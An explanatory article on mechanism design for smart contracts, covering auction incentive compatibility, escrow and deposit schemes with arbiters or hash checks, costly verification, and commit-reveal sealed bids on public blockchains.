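# Incentive Compatibility in Smart Contracts: How Mechanisms Are Designed and Where They Fail

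## What incentive compatibility means when code runs the contract

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy and extend. The program can hold money and pay it out by rules fixed beforehand, without a bank or clerk. People use smart contracts to run auctions, lend against collateral, swap currencies, hold a buyer's payment until goods arrive and count votes. The outcome depends on what the participants do. They usually know things that the program has no record of, such as how much they want an item or whether a parcel arrived, and some of them will lie or stay silent if they gain more that way than by telling the truth.

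Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that looks for rules under which participants gain nothing by lying. *Mechanism Design Basics* (Roughgarden, 2016) calls it "the science of rule-making". It starts with a desired outcome and looks for a game that produces it, whereas game theory usually takes the game as given and predicts how people will play it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the field's central term, incentive compatibility, in 1972 (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*). A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by acting as the designer intends. "Does best" has stronger and weaker definitions, and a contract that is safe under one may fail under another.

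### Types, outcomes and payments

A mechanism is the set of rules that turns participants' messages and payments into an outcome. A message might be a bid, a vote or a complaint that the goods never arrived. The outcome specifies who gets what and who pays whom. A participant's type is their private information. In the simplest auction, the type is a single number $v_i$, the most that bidder $i$ would pay for the item.

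Most of the theory assumes quasi-linear utility. *Mechanism Design Basics* (Goldner, 2023) defines this for an auction with one winner, where a bidder who wins and pays $p_i$ has utility $v_i - p_i$ and a bidder who loses has utility zero. Losing 3 therefore lowers utility by as much as gaining 3 raises it, whether the bidder is rich or poor. This assumption is convenient but often slightly wrong, because it ignores tight budgets, fear of risk, and anything a participant stands to gain outside the contract. For example, someone who has bet on a token's collapse may willingly lose money inside a contract if the loss causes the collapse.

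The designer also faces a participation constraint. Nobody has to join, and on a blockchain no one can force the owner of an account to send a transaction. Every type of participant must therefore expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.

### A second-price auction with three bidders

Suppose a seller has one item and three people want it. Ana values it at 10, Ben at 7 and Carla at 4. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey described this auction formally in 1961. Roughgarden's *8 reasons why blockchain mechanism design is hard* mentions that Goethe had already sold the manuscript of an epic poem this way in 1797. If all three bid their values, Ana wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The item goes to the person who values it most, and the seller doesn't need to know any of the values in advance.

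Ana can do no better than bid her true value of 10. Roughgarden (2010) observes in *How To Think About Algorithmic Mechanism Design* that each bidder in effect faces a take-it-or-leave-it price. For Ana, this price is the highest rival bid, which her own bid cannot change. Her bid only decides whether she buys at that price. She wants to buy when the price is below 10 and stay out when it is above 10, and a bid of exactly 10 achieves this in every case. The table shows Ana's gain for three possible bids against four possible levels of the highest rival bid.

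| Ana's bid | Rival bids 4 | Rival bids 7 | Rival bids 9 | Rival bids 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (too low) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (her value) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 (too high) | 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

No other bid beats the truthful one in any column. If Ana bids low, she can lose the item at a price she would have paid, and if she bids high, she can win it at a price above what it is worth to her. The same reasoning applies to the losing bidders. Ben would have to pay 10 to win, which is 3 more than the item is worth to him, and Carla would lose 6 by winning.

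Nothing in the table depends on what Ana believes about Ben and Carla. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, an action at least as good as any other whatever the other participants do. Writing $b_{-i}$ for everyone else's bids and $u_i$ for bidder $i$'s utility, the condition is

$$u_i(v_i, b_{-i}) \ge u_i(b_i, b_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } b_i \text{ and every } b_{-i}.$$

The participation constraint also holds, since a truthful winner never pays more than the item is worth to her. Adding a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, preserves both properties because it works like another rival bid that bidders cannot influence. The winner pays the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid, so with a reserve of 8, Ana pays 8.

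### Two weaker guarantees

If one rule changes and the winner pays her own bid, the auction becomes a first-price auction. A truthful bid then earns Ana nothing, because she would pay 10 for something worth 10 to her. To profit, she has to bid below her value, and how far below depends on what she expects the others to bid.

Take two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Suppose the rival always bids half his value. His bid is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5, so a bid of $b$ (up to 5) wins with probability $b/5$. A bidder with value $v$ expects to gain

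$$(v - b)\cdot\frac{b}{5},$$

which is largest at $b = v/2$. Halving is the best answer to halving. Economists call this a Bayesian equilibrium: each participant's strategy is best on average over the types the others might have, provided that the others play their own equilibrium strategies.

A designer can change this auction so that bidders tell the truth, by having the program halve each reported value before running the first-price auction. Reporting truthfully is then a Bayesian equilibrium, because the program does the shading that bidders would have done themselves. The revelation principle generalises this result. If a mechanism reaches an outcome in equilibrium, a direct mechanism, in which participants simply report their types, can reach the same outcome with truthful reports. The popular account published with the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics credits Allan Gibbard with the first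 version in 1973, and names Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin and, separately, Myerson among those who extended it in 1979. The principle is mostly useful in searching for mechanisms, because a theorist can look for the best truthful direct mechanism, often a tractable problem, and then translate it into something people would actually run. If no truthful direct mechanism achieves a goal, no other mechanism of the usual kind does either.

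Bayesian incentive compatibility is much weaker than dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Suppose Ana, whose value is 10, learns that her only rival has reported 4. If she reports the truth, the program halves her report and she pays 5. If she reports 4.10, she still wins, pays 2.05 and gains 7.95. Truthful reporting was her best strategy only while she didn't know her rival's report. The revelation principle also assumes that the program can receive reports in private and that nobody interferes with how it processes them, and a public ledger puts both in doubt.

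Many contracts run in stages, which calls for a third notion. Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of 2 and names a price, and Ben, who values the item at 7, accepts or refuses. Ben announces that he will refuse anything above 3. If the seller believes him, asking 3 is her best reply, and neither of them gains by changing strategy alone. Yet the arrangement rests on a bluff. Were she to ask 6, refusing would cost Ben 1, and he would accept. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules such bluffs out, because its strategies must remain best responses from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Working backwards, Ben accepts any price below 7, so the seller asks for just under 7. (A program that bound Ben beforehand to refuse would make his threat real again, which is one reason smart contracts upset results of this sort.)

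Roughgarden lists as an open question which of these notions matters most for blockchains. Describing a contract as "incentive compatible" without naming the notion is therefore incomplete.

### The setting on a blockchain

Users act on a blockchain by sending transactions from accounts. From time to time, one computer, the block producer, chooses and orders waiting transactions to form a block, which the other computers check and add to the ledger. Block producers are called miners on Bitcoin and validators or proposers on Ethereum, the most widely used blockchain for smart contracts. The network as a whole needs only a sufficiently large share of honest computers, but Roughgarden stresses that a single computer decides alone what goes into each block.

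The ledger is public, so anyone can read every balance and every value that a contract stores, and often the transactions still waiting to be added to a block. Everyone can therefore see a bid submitted in plain figures. Accounts are pseudonymous. Each one is a cryptographic key that the ledger does not tie to a name, and a person can create thousands of them at almost no cost.

Once a contract is on the chain, its code generally runs as deployed, which makes its promises believable but also makes its mistakes permanent. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, held about $491 million when researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that part of its cryptography was no longer safe. According to White's *Assume it's cooked*, nobody could patch the service because nobody can change its contracts, so the foundation could only tell users to withdraw their money. Other contracts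 can be changed, typically by a vote, but that vote is another mechanism that somebody has to design.

A contract is also inert until a transaction calls it, and it can read only what is on the ledger. Outside facts, such as a market price or an election result, have to come through a data source called an oracle. Computation is costly because a great many computers repeat every step and users pay for it. Roughgarden gives this as the main reason why exchanges that price trades by a simple formula came to dominate Ethereum, ahead of the order books that conventional exchanges keep. The cost also limits elaborate auctions. The general form of the second-price auction, which handles many items at once, already requires an infeasible amount of calculation for complex allocations on ordinary computers.

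Designers have more room on a blockchain because its rules can create or destroy units of its own currency. Roughgarden remarks that an economist who proposed printing new money and handing it to the participants would look ridiculous, yet Bitcoin pays its miners this way. Ethereum does the reverse and burns part of each transaction fee, largely to discourage deals between users and block producers. Bitcoin can't pay miners in new coins forever, because its designer capped the supply at 21 million. As that reward shrinks to nothing, fees will have to pay for the network's security, and Roughgarden considers the evidence that fees will be enough "quite weak".

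### What the textbook takes for granted

Textbook mechanisms rely on institutions that their formulas leave out. According to *Beyond Hurwicz* (Lancashire, 2026), Hurwicz held that incentive compatibility needs an outside authority to punish deviation wherever participants can mislead others about their preferences, and later designers have generally let courts, auctioneers or other institutions fill that role. Ana's auction shows how much the mechanisms depended on these institutions.

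In a textbook second-price auction, the auctioneer follows the announced rule. On a blockchain, the block producer may see Ana's bid of 10 before the auction closes. A producer who shares in the revenue can then add a fake bid of 9.99, so that Ana pays 9.99 instead of 7, even though the contract applies its rule correctly. A bidder who expects this will bid less than the item is worth to her, which turns the second-price auction back into a first-price one. Roughgarden gives this as the reason Vickrey (second-price) auctions are rare on blockchains. A block producer who wants the item can instead leave rival bids out of the block. If Ana were the producer, omitting Ben's bid would cut her price from 7 to 4.

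If Ana wins an auction and then backs out because the item has lost value, an ordinary seller can sue her. A smart contract can take only what it already holds, so it has to collect a deposit in advance, which the owner loses if the contract determines that she has misbehaved. (Blockchain developers call this loss slashing.) In an auction, a deposit equal to Ana's bid reveals the bid publicly. Deposits also limit the punishment, because a court can reach a person's house and salary, while a contract can reach only the tokens inside it, and their price may fall in a crisis caused by the misbehaviour. Roughgarden notes that the law still applies here, and prosecutors do win cases over crimes on blockchains. But there is much less legal enforcement than traditional designs assume, so more of the enforcement has to be built into the mechanism.

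Pseudonymous accounts should be added to Roughgarden's eight reasons, because textbook models count people and a contract can count only accounts. In a one-item second-price auction, an extra account doesn't help a bidder, since a second bid from the same person can only raise the price that person pays. The seller, however, can now bid under another name without help from a block producer. Rules that pay each person a fixed amount also fail. Suppose the seller offers 1 to everyone who bids, to attract more bidders. With three known people, this costs 3 out of a revenue of 7 and leaves the incentive to bid truthfully unchanged. But if Carla, who expects to lose anyway, bids zero from 50 further accounts, the seller pays out 53. Banning a bidder also fails as a punishment, because the bidder can return under a new account.

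The last assumption is that bribes are hard to enforce. Ana pays 7 only because Ben bid 7. If Ben bids nothing, she pays Carla's 4 and saves 3, so any bribe between 0 and 3 leaves both of them better off. Dominant strategies don't prevent this, because they rule out gains only for one person acting alone, not for two people acting together. Ordinarily the deal is unreliable, because Ana can refuse to pay once the auction is over and Ben knows it. With a smart contract, Ana can lock the bribe in a second program that releases it to Ben if the auction ends at the lower price, so neither has to trust the other. An agreement that pays or binds participants to act differently in the main mechanism is called a side contract.

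Few mechanisms discourage collusion with side payments. Roughgarden names posted prices, where the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, "and not much else". At a posted price of 8, Ana buys and gains 2, and she can't lower the price by paying Ben. But the seller had to guess the price, and the auction was attractive because it avoided that. At 11 nobody buys, and at 3 all three want the item and it may well go to Carla.

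### Incentive failures and coding errors

Losses from smart contracts can come from incentive failures or coding errors, though press reports tend to call them all hacks. In an incentive failure, the code does what its programmers meant it to do, but participants gain by acting in ways the programmers did not intend. In a coding error, the code itself departs from what they meant. The fake bid of 9.99 is an incentive failure. It would be a coding error if the programmer miscounted positions in the sorted list of bids, so that the contract charged the winner the third-highest bid. Ana would then win and pay 4. Once bidders noticed the error, it would also distort incentives, because Ben would gain by bidding 11, winning the item and paying only 4. Since both kinds of failure can lead to strategic behaviour, they have to be distinguished by their cause.

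The two problems need different repairs. An auditor can catch the miscounted list by comparing the program with its specification. But the fake bid would still work even if the auditor proved every line of Ana's auction correct, because the weakness is in the specification.

Two thefts from lending pools in 2026 show the difference between a flaw in incentives and a flaw in code. A lending pool lets people borrow against collateral worth more than the loan, and it relies on them repaying to get the collateral back. In February an attacker pushed the token USTRY from about $1.05 to over $100 with a single trade in a market with almost no activity, then borrowed $10.2 million against it from a pool run by YieldBlox, according to Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar*. In July an attacker borrowed about $9.05 million from Bonzo Lend after another company's price-checking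 program accepted a false price, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million*.

In the YieldBlox case, the trade at the absurd price was real, and the firm behind the oracle insisted that its product had "quoted correct prices". BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) found no flaw in the core lending contract and blamed the pool's operator for relying on a market that one trader could move. The operator had chosen a bad rule, and the code carried it out. One of the loans was for 1,000,196 USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, against 12,881 USTRY. This collateral was worth less than $14,000 at the ordinary price, so the borrower had no financial reason to repay. At Bonzo, by contrast, the token's real price never moved, as the audit firm QuillAudits reported. The checking program was supposed to accept only prices signed by an authorised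 committee, but it accepted a blank signature because it matched a blank key.

Some failures combine a coding error with a design flaw. Security firms cited in The Block's *Moonwell investigates lending market issue on Base* (2026) estimated that Moonwell, another lending service, lost about $8.7 million in August 2026. The attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token, much as in the YieldBlox attack. The contract capped how much of that token could become collateral, but QuillAudits found that the cap didn't count tokens the attacker sent directly to the contract. A programmer could have fixed the cap, but the pool would still have relied on a price that one trader could move.

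## Escrow and deposits: rewarding conduct the code cannot see

Suppose Ana wants to buy a used camera from Ben, a stranger, for a price $x$ of 100. The camera is worth $y = 130$ to her and $x' = 50$ to him, so both gain from the sale. But someone has to go first. If Ben ships first, Ana does best by keeping her money, and if Ana pays first, Ben does best by keeping the camera. Each foresees this and the sale falls through. (Strangers do trade on eBay, because they have reputations there, can sue each other and have a company in the middle.)

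With an escrow contract, Ana pays the 100 into a program that holds it until the camera arrives, so Ben knows that the money exists. But the program depends on Ana's and Ben's reports of whether a camera or a brick arrived. The designer therefore has to make lying expensive, usually by requiring a deposit.

### Two deposits and no arbiter

In the simplest design, both sides lock up extra money until the buyer confirms delivery. *Safe Remote Purchases*, example code in Vyper, a language for writing Ethereum contracts, works this way. For the camera, Ben and Ana each lock 200, and Ana's 200 includes the price of 100. When Ana confirms delivery, the contract returns 100 to her and pays 300 to Ben. If she never confirms, all 400 stays locked permanently.

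Once Ana has the camera, she gains 100 by confirming. Unfortunately she also gains 100 by confirming if the camera never arrived, because she is then down 100 instead of 200. Ben can work this out, so once both have paid in, he keeps the camera and waits. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium from that point on, Ben doesn't ship and Ana confirms anyway. (The documentation warns against using the code in production without thorough review.)

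*Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) analysed the design of BitHalo, an early escrow project that let both parties report. Ana locks 200 and Ben 100, and each then reports whether the camera arrived. If they agree, the contract completes or cancels the sale accordingly; otherwise, it destroys all the money. The table shows their gains and losses in money, excluding the camera.

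| | Ben reports "delivered" | Ben reports "not delivered" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana reports "delivered" | Ana −100, Ben +100 | Ana −200, Ben −100 |
| Ana reports "not delivered" | Ana −200, Ben −100 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

This contract rewards whoever reports first, because on a blockchain the second party can read the first report before responding. If both reported at the same moment, neither would gain by lying, since both know the truth and each expects the other to report it. But if Ben never ships the camera and reports "delivered" first, Ana loses 100 by agreeing and 200 by contradicting him. If the camera does arrive, Ana can report "not delivered" first, and Ben accepts a payoff of zero to avoid losing 100.

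Hiding the reports until both are submitted doesn't help, because Ben wants Ana to know what he has reported and can tell her. If the contract punishes him for revealing his report, he can lock 1,000 in a separate contract that returns the money only if he reported "delivered". Goharshady extends this trick to prove that, on any blockchain whose contracts can run arbitrary programs, every strictly two-party escrow for a physical good lets the seller extort a rational buyer. The proof assumes that the seller commits first.

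It also assumes that Ana cares only about her own money. If she would rather lose another 100 than let Ben get away with it, and he knows this, the extortion fails. Many people are like that, so two-deposit contracts may well work better in practice than the theorem suggests. But they then depend on the buyer's willingness to lose money to punish a cheat.

### A wager on the arbiter's decision

Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, brings back a third party, but only for disputes. The contract runs as follows.

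1. Ana pays the price $x$ into the contract.
2. Ben ships the camera.
3. Ana accepts, in which case the contract pays Ben $x$ and ends, or she disputes delivery and adds a wager $\lambda$.
4. Faced with a dispute, Ben forfeits, in which case Ana gets $x + \lambda$ back, or he counters by adding his own wager $\lambda$.
5. If Ben counters, both send evidence to an arbiter, who picks the wrong party with probability $\gamma$. The winner receives $x + \lambda$. The loser receives nothing, and the remaining $\lambda$ pays the arbiter.

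The contract also specifies what happens when either party fails to respond. If Ana doesn't respond in time, the contract treats the camera as delivered, and if Ben doesn't answer a dispute, he forfeits.

Backward induction starts with Ben's reply to a dispute. Suppose he did ship. By forfeiting he gets nothing for the camera. By countering he wins $x$ with probability $1-\gamma$ and loses his wager with probability $\gamma$, so he counters if

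$$x(1-\gamma) - \lambda\gamma > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \lambda < x\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

If he didn't ship, he wins only when the arbiter errs, and he forfeits if

$$x\gamma - \lambda(1-\gamma) < 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \lambda > x\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

If nothing arrived, Ana disputes, because Ben will forfeit and she will get everything back. If the camera arrived, accepting is worth $y - x$ to her. A false dispute leaves her with the camera, but Ben will counter, and she then loses $x + \lambda$ with probability $1-\gamma$. Her expected gain is $y - (x+\lambda)(1-\gamma)$, which is below $y - x$ exactly when $\lambda > x\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the lower limit already found. (Schwartzbach's formula counts the item's value only if the lying buyer wins, which understates her incentive to lie, but it gives the same permitted range.) Ben expects Ana to choose this way,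 so he ships, because shipping earns him $x - x' = 50$ and keeping the camera earns him nothing.

Honest conduct is therefore the unique subgame perfect equilibrium whenever

$$x\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} < \lambda < x\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

Some wager satisfies this only if $\gamma$ is below one half. Setting $\lambda = x$ always falls inside the range, and each wrong move in a dispute then costs the person who makes it at least $x(1-2\gamma)$. Schwartzbach gives this figure as the contract's security margin, the amount a participant loses by the best available departure from the intended conduct. For a price of 100:

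| Arbiter's error rate $\gamma$ | Smallest wager | Largest wager | Margin in a dispute at $\lambda = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11 | 900 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 67 | 150 | 20 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 0 |

The margin for the whole sale can be smaller than the figure in the last column. A seller who never ships, and forfeits when the buyer complains, gives up only his profit $x - x'$. Ben's profit is 50, but it would be 3 if the camera were worth 97 to him. A buyer who complains about an unshipped item gets her money back, so the harm is mostly wasted time.

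The guarantee also doesn't make shipping a dominant strategy for Ben. If he believed Ana would accept whatever happened, he would gain by not shipping. He ships because he expects her to dispute an empty delivery, and she would dispute it because she expects him to forfeit.

### How good the arbiter has to be

Changing the wagers cannot remove the limit of one half. The contract works only if an honest seller counters and a dishonest one forfeits, and by that stage the two differ only in their chance of winning. If the arbiter gives them the same chance, any wager that leads the honest seller to counter will lead the dishonest one to counter too.

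Schwartzbach does find ways to trade the size of the wager against the margin. If the winner also takes the loser's wager, the contract can reach any margin $\varepsilon$ with

$$\lambda = \frac{x\gamma + \varepsilon}{1-2\gamma}.$$

With an error rate of 0.4, a margin of 80 then requires a wager of 600, and someone else has to pay the arbiter. Alternatively, the contract can keep both wagers whoever wins. A wager of 50 is then enough, but the margin at an error rate of 0.1 falls from 80 to 40, and an honest seller who wins his dispute still loses his 50. Even a coin toss can serve as the arbiter if $\lambda = x$. Honesty remains an equilibrium, but the margin is zero, so nobody has a reason to prefer it. The coin toss is attractive because neither party has to submit evidence showing a name and address.

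An arbiter can have a low overall error rate and still rule against every honest seller. Suppose 95 of every 100 disputes come from buyers who really received nothing. An arbiter who always sides with the buyer is wrong only 5% of the time, but every false dispute succeeds, and buyers will file many more false disputes once they notice. The inequalities hold only if the error rate is below one half for honest buyers and for honest sellers separately. Ana and Ben must also believe that both rates are below one half, because their choices depend on the rates they expect.

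It is not obvious where such an arbiter would come from. Schwartzbach suggests paid juries such as Kleros, which rewards jurors for voting with the majority, but notes that nobody had measured its error rate. The rate probably rises with the value of the item, since a larger prize justifies a larger bribe. *Accord* (2026), a design for jury arbitration, recommends that applications submit only disputes worth less than it would cost to buy the outcome or bribe the jurors. Its worked example is a dispute over 2,000 USDC of freelance work.

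Transaction fees also reduce the margin. If each move costs a fee $\tau$, the margin at $\lambda = x$ falls to $x(1-2\gamma) - \tau$. This hardly matters on a sale of 100. On a sale of 10 with an error rate of 0.4, the margin before fees is only 2, so a fee of 3 makes it negative. An honest seller then loses on average by countering, and the buyer can keep both the goods and the money.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. When the error rate is 0.4, an honest Ben who counters has a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 100. He would gain 20 on average, but many people would turn down that bet. If he weighs a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain, he counters only when the error rate is below one third. If Ana suspects this, she can open a dispute even though she has the camera. A smaller wager makes Ben more willing to counter, but a wager below 67 would tempt a risk-neutral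 cheat.

### Digital goods and the hash check

For some goods, the contract can act as the arbiter. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) considers the sale of a file. The seller publishes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if the file does, and locks a deposit. The buyer locks the price and her own deposit. The seller then sends the file, encrypted for the buyer and signed with his key. If the file matches the published hash, she is supposed to accept, and the contract then pays the seller and returns both deposits.

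If the buyer complains, she has to forward the seller's signed message, and the contract recomputes the hash. If it doesn't match, the seller loses his deposit and the buyer gets all her money back; otherwise, the buyer loses her deposit and the seller gets the price. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari find that honest conduct is the only subgame perfect equilibrium for any deposits above zero. That fits Schwartzbach's formula, in which the smallest wager approaches zero as the error rate does.

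The contract still depends on the buyer knowing the right hash beforehand. A matching hash proves that she got the file she was promised, but not that the film is any good. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest selling physical goods the same way, by locking them in a box and selling its digital key. But someone still has to check that the camera was in the box when it was locked, so the sale needs an arbiter again.

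The equilibrium analysis also has a gap, because it assumes that an honest buyer complains and leaves out the option of falsely accepting a bad delivery. Suppose the price is 100, each deposit is 20, and the seller sends a garbage string that nobody can decrypt. The buyer has nothing valid to forward, and if she complains with garbage, the contract destroys both deposits and the price, so she loses 120. If she accepts the garbage, she loses only 100 and the seller is paid in full. The two-deposit contract had the same problem, since going along with a lie was cheaper than contesting it. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study a simplified version that drops the garbage option and refunds the buyer on any mismatch. They find that binding threats break even that version, though not the contract with an arbiter.

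A buyer who wants to harm the seller can also submit garbage after receiving a good file, giving up her deposit of 20 to make the seller lose 120. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari say their analysis doesn't cover people who will pay to hurt someone, and they suggest larger deposits as a partial remedy. With deposits of 100, the buyer would have to give up 100 to make the seller lose 200.

Spite can also be cheap under Schwartzbach's contract if the arbiter errs often enough. With a wager of 100 and an error rate of 0.1, a false dispute costs Ana 80 on average and costs Ben 20. At an error rate of 0.4, it costs her 20 and him 80. A less accurate arbiter therefore makes honesty less profitable and malice cheaper.

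### Larger deposits or more frequent checks

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari propose raising deposits without limit to make cheating as unattractive as necessary. In a smart contract, however, the fine has to come out of a deposit, so even honest participants must lock up the whole amount. They can't earn a return on that money elsewhere and may have to borrow it. Textbook mechanisms don't require this deposit, so the designer can threaten any fine, and it costs nothing if nobody ever has to pay it.

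*Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2019) includes this cost in the design problem. A seller has to send a file, which costs him 1. He then reports to the contract whether he sent it, while the buyer reports nothing, perhaps for privacy or because she is offline. With probability $\alpha$ the contract requires proof, which costs the seller $c$. Locking an amount $D$ until the sale ends costs $\delta D$.

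A seller who lies collects any payment that comes without a check just as an honest one does, so that payment does nothing to encourage honesty. Only the payment that follows a successful proof separates them. Call it $t$. The seller receives it with probability $\alpha$ and pays $c$ to get it, and it has to make up for the cost of sending the file:

$$\alpha(t - c) \ge 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} + c.$$

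The contract must already hold $t$, so $1/\alpha + c$ is also the smallest total deposit. Halving the chance of a check roughly doubles the money that has to sit in the contract. The cost of checks and locked money together is $\alpha(1-\delta)c + \delta(1/\alpha + c)$, which is lowest at

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{(1-\delta)c}},\; 1\right\}.$$

Suppose sending the file costs $10, a proof costs $2.50, and locking up money costs 1% of the amount over the life of the sale. The optimal probability of a check is then about one in five.

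| Chance of a check | Total deposit (dollars) | Expected cost of checks and locked money (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 12.50 | 2.60 |
| 50% | 22.50 | 1.46 |
| 20% | 52.50 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 202.50 | 2.15 |
| 2% | 502.50 | 5.07 |

If locked money cost 4% instead, the frequency of checks would roughly double to 41%, and the deposit would fall to about 27 dollars. The sale is worth making only if the gains from trade cover these costs, so some trades that would benefit both sides will not happen.

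The buyer can supply the whole deposit, and several ways of paying it out cost the same overall. In the version that suits her best, the seller receives all 52.50 if the contract checks him and he proves delivery, and nothing if it doesn't check. He breaks even on average, but four times in five he sends the file for free, which few real sellers would accept. Mamageishvili and Schlegel assume that the seller doesn't mind risk, and note that more equal payments would make sense if he did.

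The seller may also be the only one who knows what a proof costs him. If his proofs are cheap, he can pretend they are expensive, so the contract has to pay him extra not to. This also raises the deposit.

The deposit can be much smaller if the contract uses the buyer's report, because it then needs to check only when she says that the file hasn't arrived. In equilibrium she tells the truth and the seller sends the file, so no check takes place. The total deposit falls to $\max\{1, c\}$, which is 10 dollars in the example, and the cost of locking it falls from 1.02 dollars to 10 cents. (At exactly this deposit the buyer is indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so a real contract would require slightly more.) The reduction has the same source as in Schwartzbach's escrow, where the arbiter works only if the buyer complains.

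The threat of a check still has to be real. Without checks, honest trade can be an equilibrium, but there are others in which the seller never sends the file. The parties might refuse to sign because each expects one of those.

### What payments can achieve with partial information

An arbiter, a hash and a random check all give the contract some evidence about what people did. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, asks what a designer can do with evidence of any kind. Take a game with a finite number of possible endings. A table $U$ lists what each participant gets in each ending. The contract doesn't observe the ending, only a signal, and a second table $\Phi$ gives the probability of each signal in each ending. The designer chooses a table $\Lambda$ of what each participant pays after each signal. Expected payoffs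 then become

$$E = U - \Lambda\Phi.$$

Negative entries in $\Lambda$ are compensation. Each participant deposits the largest amount that any signal could cost them, and gets back what remains.

The main result is that a designer can produce every table of payoffs $E$ if and only if $\Phi$ has a left inverse. This requires at least as many signals as endings, and no ending's signal probabilities may be a weighted combination of those of other endings. Very noisy signals can still satisfy this condition, so Schwartzbach's reading that the contract must be able to infer essentially everything that happened is a little too strong. Noise instead affects how large the deposits must be.

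However, a designer seldom needs every table of payoffs. The camera sale has four possible endings, because Ben ships or doesn't and Ana accepts or refuses. The contract can receive three signals: Ana accepted, the oracle blames Ana, or the oracle blames Ben. Both endings in which Ana accepts produce the same signal, so the contract can't charge Ben for an empty parcel that she accepted. It doesn't have to, because Ana already loses 100 by accepting one.

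Schwartzbach works this case for $x = 100$, $x' = 50$ and an oracle that errs 10% of the time, and asks for a margin equal to the full price. Ana's deposit comes to 225 and Ben's to about 56. If the oracle blames Ana, she loses all 225, and if it blames Ben, she receives 25. The 25 is there because of the oracle's mistakes. When Ana truthfully refuses an empty parcel, she has a 10% chance of losing 225, which costs her 22.50 on average, and a 90% chance of receiving 25, which exactly makes up for it. In general the deposits are

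$$\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)}{1-2\varepsilon}\,x \text{ for the buyer} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,x' \text{ for the seller,}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the oracle's error rate. At 0.4 Ana would have to lock 600, and at 0.49 she would have to lock 5,100 to buy a camera for 100. Such a scheme is still incentive compatible in the subgame perfect sense, but nobody would use it.

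If everyone can see the earlier moves, the requirement that each wrong move cost the player at least a given margin is a set of linear inequalities in the payments. Linear programming can then efficiently find the cheapest scheme or show that none exists. When participants move without seeing what others did, even computing an equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general, and Schwartzbach conjectures that finding the best payments is at least as hard. In either case, for a given game and set of signals, the largest deposit has to grow in proportion to the margin the designer wants.

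The calculation also assumes that the designer knows $x'$, the value of the camera to Ben. This value is Ben's type, and he has a reason to understate it because his deposit is proportional to it. The wager $\lambda = x$ in the earlier escrow contract requires only the price, which both parties have already agreed on, but it gives a margin in disputes of $x(1-2\gamma)$, or 80 in this example, instead of the full 100.

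## Auctions on a public ledger: hidden bids and fake bids

A second-price auction needs sealed bids, but anyone can read what a contract stores. Hashes and deposits, which can keep the seller of a file honest, can also seal a bid on a public ledger. Bidders first commit to their bids without disclosing them, then open them only after the commitment deadline.

### Commit, then reveal

Suppose Ana wants to bid 10. She picks a long random number and computes a hash of her bid, the random number and her account address. In the commit phase, she sends the contract only this hash, together with a deposit. Nobody can work out her bid from the hash, and she can't find a different bid that produces the same hash. In the reveal phase, she sends her bid and the random number, and the contract recomputes the hash. If it matches the one she committed, the contract counts her bid and returns the deposit.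 If she doesn't reveal her bid in time, the contract burns the deposit or gives it to someone else.

Without the random number, a rival could hash every price from 0.01 to 100.00, which is only 10,000 hashes, and look for the one that matches Ana's. Without the address, he could copy her hash, wait for her to open it and then open his copy the same way. Every bidder must put down the same deposit so that its size doesn't reveal the bid.

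Some ways of sealing a bid keep it secret but still let others exploit it. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, give the example of the Pedersen scheme, which seals a bid $m$ as $g^m h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is random. A dishonest seller can divide Ana's commitment by $g$ to get a valid commitment to $m-1$. The seller doesn't know what it contains, but once Ana opens hers at 10, the seller can open the other at 9, and Ana pays 9. An auction therefore needs a non-malleable scheme, in which nobody can turn one commitment into a related one.

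### Bids that stay sealed

The contract can't force bidders to reveal their bids, so it needs a rule for unrevealed ones. If it waits for them, anyone can stall the sale by committing to a bid and never revealing it. If it restarts the auction, the seller has already learned some of the bids. The practical choice is to count an unrevealed bid as zero, but without a deposit this lets people commit to several bids and decide later which to reveal.

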